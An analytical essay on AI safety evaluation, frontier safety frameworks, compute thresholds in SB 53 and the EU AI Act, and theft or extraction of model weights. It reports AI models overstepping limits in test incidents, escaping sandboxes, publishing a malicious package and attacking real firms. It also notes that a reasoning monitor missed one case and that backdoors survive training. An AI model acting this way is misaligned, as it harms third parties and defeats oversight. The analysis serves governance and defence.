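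In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a scheme that can include such harms. They drew on a change in safety engineering. Engineers once tested each component of a plant and added up the results to judge the safety of the whole. That approach fails where people and software interact freely, because the interaction can cause accidents even when each part works.

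They therefore divided the evaluation of AI systems into three layers, each of which adds context. In their example of false information, a capability evaluation measures how often a system makes factual errors. A human interaction evaluation tests whether people believe the errors, which depends on who they are and how the application presents its answers. A systemic impact evaluation assesses effects on society, such as declining trust in shared sources of news, which depend partly on whether fact-checkers and other authorities exist. The patients who give up would show up in the second layer, where evaluators check whether a system works equally well for different groups.

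Despite its name, the capability layer covers a model's training data and the filters around the model as well as its answers, so an evaluator working at this layer could look for a backdoor. Weidinger and colleagues give little attention to the organisation that trains the model, although they mention that a wider safety audit may examine its governance, and their second layer includes harm to the workers who label disturbing training material.

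The group then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that it knew of up to 10 October 2023. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6% of these evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically, covering more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023, and found the same concentration on models in isolation.

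These shares are based on the number of publications, so a study that follows patients for months counts as one, even though it may take more work than a dozen automated tests. Rauh and colleagues offer two explanations for the imbalance. Developers publish capability tests when they announce new models, and outside researchers can query a model through its API but usually can't see its training data or filters. The second explanation also explains why most evaluations within the capability layer examine outputs and few examine data.

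Newer work describes a similar pattern but doesn't repeat the count by layer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, an October 2025 paper on disagreement among human labellers, only restates the three layers. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews in which most safety evaluations test single answers to prompts that researchers wrote, alongside a small but growing number of studies of longer conversations. It also reports that studies with human data make up about 9% of papers at leading computer science venues. That is close to the 9.1% for human interaction, but the two figures measure different things. The shares from 2023 can't show how developers divide their testing in 2026.

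### Is safety a property of the model?

Most evaluators in 2023 thus examined the model and left out its context. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that this is a mistake because, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety without specifying where and how people will use the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures its reader to a harmful web page or attachment. The text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as thousands of honest emails do. The email is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the fraudster doesn't need to show to the model that writes the text. To avoid writing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

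Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for business emails, ten of them from fraudsters, and nothing in the requests distinguishes those ten from the rest. Any refusal rule will affect both groups at the same rate. If the model refuses half of all requests, it stops five fraudulent emails and 4,995 honest ones. Better training doesn't improve this ratio, because the model never receives the information that separates the groups.

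Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to disinformation. A propagandist could have even a model that never stated a falsehood summarise true news stories, then place the summaries in a misleading context. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong at the point where an attack reaches its target. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of known malicious sites, which work whether a person or a model wrote the text.

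The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They also name exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them, and the same goes for long passages of memorised copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without consent, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept because the public loses much less when a model refuses every nude than when it refuses every email.

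O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful. This is a modest claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of it by saying that work on models is not useless. The stronger objection is that some hazards are present in the weights before anyone has chosen a use, and every application built on those weights inherits them.

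### Which hazards belong to the model

Khlaaf's distinction between a hazard and a risk resolves much of the disagreement. A backdoor is a hazard that exists in the weights whether or not a hospital ever installs the model. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the risk is not a property of the model, because the likelihood and severity of the harm depend on the application. A backdoored assistant could do a lot of damage if it controls the appointment book, but may do little if it only drafts replies for a clerk.

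The objection to their view is strong for backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived further fine-tuning and safety training, so a firm that adapts a model can't count on removing one. If 1,000 firms build on the same backdoored model and each has a 95% chance of containing the damage, about 50 will fail, whereas the developer could protect all 1,000 by keeping the backdoor out. The firms still need their own limits, because protection against poisoned models from suppliers is an open problem, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

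The two sides divide differently over dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, for example, is copied along with its weights. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to measure such abilities to give defenders early warning. Trained refusals are less durable because fine-tuning can remove them, an attack NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns the skill. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may also make the model less capable in general and worse at recognising harmful content. O'Keefe is therefore right that some measures belong at the model level, but refusals alone are weak protection when a model's weights are public.

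The essay's biology example is less secure than its phishing example. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that instructions for making pathogens are already on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work. That argument depends on how much help a model gives, so it could become false as models improve. The phishing argument doesn't depend on the model's abilities, because even a very capable model can't inspect a web page that nobody has shown it.

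The hidden instructions in the hospital's email belong at both the model and application levels, because every application inherits the model's weakness, but the firm's permissions determine whether a patient loses an appointment as a result. Almost all the evidence about patients who give up after too many questions comes from observing the application in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also note that a developer can have context that its model lacks. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and notice a pattern that no single request reveals. They consider this kind of review much easier than building safety into the model, but it works only while the company controls access to the weights.

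They wrote about models in public use, but their principle also applies before release. When a developer tests an unreleased model that tends to work around restrictions, the context is the developer's own network. The danger depends on the model's behaviour and also on which computers the test system can reach, what passwords are stored there and who is watching.

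## Frameworks for the companies that develop models

The largest developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle such dangers ("frontier" models are the most capable of their day). Each framework covers the company's own conduct, so the unit of analysis is the developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that these voluntary documents later served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Hazards that the companies initially left out therefore had a good chance of being left out of the laws too.

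### From a feared harm to a safeguard

In a framework, the company first describes how a model could help to cause a catastrophe, for example by coaching someone with little training through the production of a known pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, which is the level of skill at which the model could realistically do this, and tests its models against it. Each threshold comes with security measures, which protect the model's weights from theft, and safety measures, such as filters on dangerous answers, which limit what customers can do with the model. If a model crosses the threshold before these measures are ready, the company should withhold it.

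OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels and recommends a degree of security for each.

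Anthropic's original policy made the firmest promise, which GovAI describes as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that general promise and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the edition in force since July 2026, relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its current risks are acceptable, and sets rules for outside review of these reports. Readers now have to judge that argument, whereas under the old policy they could ask whether Anthropic had crossed a line without the required safeguards.

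Two public documents, a voluntary code and a law, use the same scheme. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but the chapter shows companies how to meet binding duties under the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though they choose their own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both documents.

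| Framework | Severe risks | Theft of weights and insiders | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated AI research | Security measures against theft | Risk Reports can include models that only staff use |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Security controls from the High threshold upwards | Includes major new agents that only staff use |
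| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control | A recommended security level for each threshold | Safety review before large internal deployments, for advanced AI-research capabilities |
| EU code, July 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks that the developer identifies | Explicitly covers theft and insiders | Covers development as well as release, where the AI Act applies |
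| SB 53, 2025 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; models that evade control | Developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Developer must assess the risk and send summaries to the state |

Every row has something in every column, so these documents cover much more of what happens inside the developer than the lists from OWASP, NIST or MITRE. The entries differ in depth, however. When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers, meaning people who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. The employee who sells the weights in the hospital example is probably one of them. The EU code calls for companies to screen staff and counts a model that tries to copy out its own weights as an insider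 threat.

Most of these documents also cover theft indirectly. Their thresholds describe what a model can do, and companies add security measures once a model can do it. A model below every threshold may still be worth stealing, and someone who buys the stolen copy may use it to defraud people, but the capability thresholds give the company no reason to guard the model's weights more closely.

### What the entry conditions exclude

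According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, under its public framework OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Requiring a hazard to meet all five criteria excludes many candidates, even if each criterion is lenient. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of candidates met each criterion and the criteria were independent, only about 33% (0.8⁵) would meet all five. In practice the criteria overlap, so the true share would differ.

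The hazards from the hospital example fit OpenAI's criteria poorly. Cancelled appointments harm patients, but far fewer than thousands. A backdoor could be severe in some applications, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase can't measure it. Copying the weights is something an employee does, not a capability of the model, so OpenAI handles it through security controls.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. This criticism is strongest on measurability, because a company cannot test for a risk until someone has devised a test, and how hard a risk is to measure has little to do with how large it is. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second tier of "Research Categories", which includes models that hide their abilities and models that undermine safeguards. OpenAI studies these categories,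 but they do not trigger the same safeguards as the tracked categories.

There is still a good reason for strict conditions. A threshold can delay a product worth billions of dollars, so a company's managers will contest any threshold that rests on a vague fear. If minor harms could trigger the same process, the company would either stop constantly or learn to ignore the process. OWASP's argument for keeping its list to ten entries, that people are more likely to act on a short list, also applies here.

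Companies disagree about which risks their frameworks should cover. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, but Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the new one no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own thresholds. The EU code also names it. Both companies were looking at the same kind of model from the same position, as its developer. They differed on whether to manage the hazard through capability thresholds or, as OpenAI chose, mainly through rules on how customers may use its products. Comparing the frameworks by unit of analysis would therefore not show that OpenAI's leaves manipulation out.

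### A threshold measured in computing power

SB 53 applies to companies based on the computing power used to train their models. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework.

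A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at

6 × weights in use × pieces of text.

Training a model that uses 500 billion weights at a time on 30 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the law's threshold. If the developer then uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scored attempts at tasks, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

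In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that many of the models used considerably less and that the figure includes training after the first stage. The low figure therefore cannot be explained by Anthropic leaving out a stage that California counts.

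The law very probably still applies to Anthropic. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a single model above the threshold makes the company a frontier developer. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million, and it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered.

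The law does not necessarily cover each of Anthropic's models. The company must publish a report only when it releases a frontier model, and it must report only incidents that involve frontier models. Neither duty applies to a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, even if it is more capable than last year's model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Anthropic may choose to treat all its models alike, but a competitor that never trains a model above the compute threshold would have no duties under the act, however capable its models were.

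Better training methods will widen this gap. Suppose a given level of skill takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and each year's improvements halve that number. After two years, a developer can reach the same skill with 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold. To keep its definitions current, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

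The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can, on other grounds, designate a model trained with less compute. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore come under the EU's rules for the most powerful models, though it is outside California's definition.

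Compute has a great advantage as an entry condition because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training. Tests of capability come later and depend on the tester's skill. A possible alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use it with other measures to set common limits on their progress. But Kaplan points out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, where models learn much of how to write code and solve scientific problems. A law that replaced compute with loss would therefore still have a gap, though a different one.

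### Deployers, smaller developers and modified models

The company frameworks don't bind the hospital or the software firm behind its booking assistant. SB 53 doesn't either, because neither organization trains a frontier model. They benefit if the model's developer follows its framework, but they have no say in whether it does. A smaller developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model but has less than $500 million in revenue has some duties under SB 53, such as reporting serious incidents, but needn't publish a framework. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so these choices of scope now matter beyond California.

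Revenue shows roughly what a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to what the company's model can do. A start-up with plenty of investment but few customers could train a model as dangerous as a richer company's, and might have fewer people guarding it.

People who modify published weights are harder to classify. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion pieces of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold for modifying it is 4 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the published model on 10 million pieces of text to remove its refusals takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/600,000 of the threshold.

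The one-third rule spares thousands of harmless modifiers, such as a clinic that teaches a model its own abbreviations, from duties that only a large developer could meet. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. The original developer can assess in advance how easily others could remove its safeguards, and under the EU code developers should consider this. Once it has published the model, though, the developer can't withdraw the copies. No framework in the table gives the person who removed the refusals a routine duty to test the result.

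### Models that broke out of tests

Internal use is the hardest test for frameworks about developers, because customers and regulators see so little of it. Incidents made public in the summer of 2026 showed that its risks were real. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July, and Google made its own disclosure in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test by finding information online and guessing credentials.

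Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this can happen. It covers four incidents, the original three and one that Anthropic found later. All took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal when measuring what a model can do.

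Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get a phone number to register an email address, failed, and found a disposable email service instead. It used an address from that service to open an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

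Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

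At first Anthropic thought the models had simply mistaken the internet for a simulation, but it revised this view after replaying parts of the records with altered evidence. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. It found no hidden goals and no attempts to conceal evidence. The most reassuring case had been a research model that stopped by itself, but in most replays that model continued its attack.

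Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with the same flaw. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They did better than Mythos 5 in the exercise, but how they would act on the real internet remains uncertain.

Responsibility fell on several levels. The partner's misconfigured environment let the models out, the models' tendencies led them to use the open connection for break-ins, and the developer ran them for between 10 and 34 hours at a time without noticing. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, and has since set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. Even a list about developers can miss part of a developer-level hazard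 if it covers only testing on the developer's own machines. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts of model activity missed an incident from January 2026. Staff did not find it until August, while preparing transcripts for outside investigators. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found no other case as serious. In Anthropic's tests of new monitors, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. One type that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to judge that the actions had no real consequences.

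These incidents fit the internal-use column of the table almost perfectly, but they fall below most of the frameworks' definitions of severe harm. SB 53 covers internal use, yet it misses most of what has gone wrong there so far. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer can also be reportable, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

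One could defend that result because a law about catastrophes would lose its focus if it covered every break-in, and ordinary computer-crime law already protects the owners of the systems. But small incidents are the best available evidence about whether a company could prevent a large one, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. OpenAI's framework at least draws attention to the danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the framework's prominent treatment of misalignment during internal deployment a clear improvement but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate.

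### Whether the AI Act covers testing

The European Commission is now trying to establish whether its rules apply. Its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, and that one topic of the requests was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of that company's yearly sales.

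The dispute is about Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development work on AI systems or models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) sets out both readings, as Euronews reported them. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service just because the agent escaped from a test, and says the law's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

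An unnamed Commission official agreed that the office would not enforce the act in the testing phase, but said the act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why the public would want protection, but it doesn't show that the act provides it, because a regulator needs both a victim and a rule that covers the testing phase.

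The text partly supports both sides. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Mythos 5 was acting in the real world. But the act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation that gathers data on a system's intended purpose, which suggests that real-world testing has to be deliberate. Anthropic had planned a simulation, which favours Scannell's position, at least for the test itself.

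The Commission has a better route through Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If a company releases a model, the Commission can ask whether the company properly assessed what happened during development, without having to show that an escape amounts to a release. People familiar with the matter seem to have had something similar in mind when they told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

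That route works for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released, but much less well for the internal research model, and so for the unreleased version in the hospital example. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which appeared before the incidents, argues that the act often covers internal use too. On its reading, using a system in the EU triggers the act whether the users are customers or staff, and a separate exemption in Article 2(6) is narrow because it covers only models developed and used solely for scientific research. A model that writes a company's ordinary software would not qualify. But the paper accepts that experiments before release do not by themselves bring a model under the act. A developer that only ever tests a model therefore has the strongest claim to the exemption, even if that model is its most capable.

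### Who checks the developer

Where regulators can't see internal use, the public depends on the developer's own assessment, or on outsiders the developer lets in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of such access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, a capability that several frameworks treat as a severe risk. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,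 so readers have to trust METR's judgement even where they might have interpreted the evidence differently.

For the test incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and continues only if both sides agree.

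## Theft of model weights

The frontier frameworks and laws all address the theft of model weights, only partly because of the developer's lost income. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that weights are valuable to a thief because they are the result of computing, data and better training methods, on which the developer spends heavily. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

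A thief who copies the finished weights avoids these costs and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running such a model below $0.005 per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so generating 750 million words would cost less than $5,000. But frontier weights take up terabytes and need many specialised chips, so the employee in the hospital example would probably sell them to an organisation that has the hardware.

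Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer can't filter the thief's requests, close the thief's account or withdraw the model. The thief can also fine-tune the model to remove its trained refusals. If an employee sold the weights, dismissing them and changing the passwords makes another theft harder, but the buyer still has the file and can pass it on.

Theft can also endanger people who use the original model. OWASP's *LLM10*, the 2023 entry on Model Theft, points out that attackers can experiment on a stolen model undetected and so prepare better prompt injections. Someone who wants to disrupt the hospital's bookings would otherwise have to test emails on the live assistant, where staff might notice. With a copy of the model, the attacker can test thousands of versions in private and send only one that works.

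A developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft, because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $900 million, and a safeguard costing $3 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The safeguard would save the developer an average of only $1 million a year, so the developer wouldn't buy it, even though it would save society as a whole $10 million a year. RAND similarly argues that companies have always had a commercial motive to protect their models, but that the public's security may require more protection than that motive would produce.

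### Copying the weights and imitating the model

Weight exfiltration means copying the file that contains a model's weights. In model extraction, the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers without accessing that file.

In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which they used to fine-tune a small Meta model into one they called Alpaca. OWASP refers to this kind of work as research rather than an attack, but notes that an attacker could use the same method to copy a proprietary model. It adds that the questions have to be well chosen, some of the answers will be wrong, and the imitation is never complete.

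| | Weight exfiltration | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | An exact copy | A new model that imitates part of the original's behaviour |
| Access needed | The computers that hold the weights, or a person who can reach them | An account with the API, or an application built on the model |
| Likely traces | Unusual file access or large transfers inside the company | Unusual numbers or patterns of questions |
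| Who can prevent it | Whoever holds the weights, usually the developer | The developer, and in part the firm that runs the application |

Limiting how many questions each account can ask is only a partial defence against extraction. If a developer allows each account 1,000 questions a day, an imitator who wants a million answers needs almost three years with one account, but only a day with 1,000 accounts. The developer therefore also has to recognise when the same imitator controls many accounts.

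At least one attack falls between the two. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which OWASP lists as a reference, showed that an attacker could recover one layer of a commercial model's actual weights through its API. The attack used numbers that some APIs return with the text, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. One layer is not enough to run the model, but the result explains why OWASP now advises firms to restrict access to these numbers.

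### From Model Theft to Unbounded Consumption

OWASP's 2023 entry on Model Theft covered both exfiltration and extraction. Two of its six examples describe ordinary exfiltration. In one, an attacker exploits a misconfigured network to reach a company's model repository, and in the other, a disgruntled employee leaks the model. The remaining four start with questions or prompts sent to the model.

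The 2025 edition of OWASP's list has no entry called Model Theft. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* is about applications that let people use a model without limit. The first four examples in that entry concern overloaded services and ruinous bills, and the last three concern theft. The table compares the two texts.

| | Model Theft, 2023 | Unbounded Consumption, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder reaches the model repository | Example and attack scenario | Absent |
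| An employee leaks the model | Example and attack scenario | Absent |
| A security failure in the supply chain leaks details of the model | Attack scenario | Absent |
| Someone collects answers to build an imitation | Three examples and a scenario | Two examples and a scenario |
| Someone gets past the input filters and obtains weights indirectly | Example and attack scenario | Example and attack scenario |
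| Access controls for repositories and training environments | First of nine remedies | Thirteenth of fifteen remedies |
| Checks of the repository's access logs | A remedy of their own | Replaced by monitoring of resource use |
| Physical security | Part of one remedy | Absent |

OWASP thus kept only the attacks made through the model, but it also kept much of the protection against attacks that bypass it. In 2023 OWASP explained that access controls were particularly important against insiders and badly configured systems. The 2025 edition recommends the same controls without that explanation. It also still describes restricting the model's access to networks and internal services as relevant to "insider risks and threats", although none of the examples involves an insider.

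How much this matters depends on how people use the entry. An auditor who works through all fifteen remedies will still ask who can open the model repository. A trainer who builds a lesson around the seven examples, or a tester who tries out the six scenarios, will probably leave out the employee.

OWASP (2024) announced the new edition without mentioning Model Theft. It said that Unbounded Consumption expanded the old entry on denial of service to include resource management and unexpected costs. Scott Clinton, who co-led the project, gave ReversingLabs the same explanation, citing the money and capacity that larger applications use. The closest thing to a reason for the merger is the entry's statement that disrupting a service, draining its owner's funds and cloning a model's behaviour "all depend on a common class of security vulnerability".

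Treating the three together is reasonable because each usually requires many queries, so a quota hinders them all. But this doesn't explain the omission of the intruder and the employee, who need no queries.

A taxonomy of application risks can still include the theft of model weights. The firm behind the hospital's assistant rents its model, but another firm might download a published model and fine-tune it on a hospital's emails. That firm's weights are a trade secret and may contain memorised details about patients. Its programmers are among OWASP's intended readers, and they can cut back an employee's excessive access to the weights.

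Soon after the 2025 edition came out, Harang argued in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* that the entry's remedies don't match its title. Harang, a specialist in language-model security, had contributed to the previous edition but not to this one. Harang argued that, apart from obvious measures such as quotas, the remedies address the attacks that unlimited consumption makes possible rather than limiting consumption itself. Harang also doubted that some of them work, because watermarks, hidden marks in a model's output, don't stop anyone from imitating the model, and it was unclear how training against hostile inputs would help.

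Harang was also puzzled by the advice to keep a central inventory of models, which seems to have little to do with consumption. In the 2023 text, OWASP recommended the inventory because a single register with access controls and logs makes it harder to reach models without permission. The advice lost that purpose when OWASP moved it to a different heading. Harang still considered the list as a whole a net good. The mismatch has one benefit, since a reader who wonders why the access controls are there may think of the missing hazards.

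### Weights a firm receives and weights it holds

The 2026 edition kept this arrangement. Respan (2026), which sells tests for AI agents, describes the theft covered by the current Unbounded Consumption entry as theft "through cloning". Invicti reports that OWASP rewrote the entry around cost because an attacker can now trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing. OWASP therefore added spending caps and limits that count tokens as well as requests. These measures also make extraction more expensive, but they have no effect on a copied weights file.

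Respan also provides a table that matches entries across the three editions and lists Model Theft as "merged into" Unbounded Consumption. This is accurate for the heading, but someone who updates an old security questionnaire by replacing Model Theft with Unbounded Consumption could lose the question about employees without noticing.

OWASP also covers weights in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, which mainly concerns models and data that a firm gets from others. In its scenarios, attackers publish a manipulated model, take over a supplier's account or insert malicious code into a file that adapts a model to a new task. According to Respan, the 2026 edition also covers a model file that "turns out not to be what it claims". The main defences are digital signatures and hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one byte of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so the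 firm can check the file by comparing its hash with the one the supplier published.

These checks protect the integrity of the weights a firm receives but not the confidentiality of the weights it holds. The copy that the developer's employee sells would pass all of them, because it is identical to the original. Harang had already noted that the 2025 entry was mostly about integrity. The entry does include some advice that helps with confidentiality, such as encrypting models on phones and other devices and regularly reviewing suppliers' security. The hospital's software firm could ask its model developer in such a review who can copy the weights, but OWASP doesn't suggest that question.

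The theft also fits poorly under Sensitive Information Disclosure. That category covers proprietary data that reaches an unauthorised channel, and weights are proprietary data. But the channels Respan lists, such as logs, tool calls and the timing of answers, all belong to a running application, whereas the employee takes the file from storage.

OWASP deals with the subject in a separate guide, the AI Exchange. Its *3. Development-time threats* calls for protecting the computers on which organisations develop AI, and lists model parameters (the weights) among the sensitive information there. The 2026 list has an appendix that matches its ten entries to nine other frameworks, but the AI Exchange isn't among the nine that Invicti names. A RAND guide to security controls still cites the old entry "LLM10: Model Theft", although LLM10 now stands for Improper Output Handling.

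### RAND's 38 ways to steal weights

RAND's 2024 study takes the developer as its unit of analysis and deals almost entirely with theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and others from national security agencies and the wider security industry. Many of them therefore had access to information that OWASP's voters lacked.

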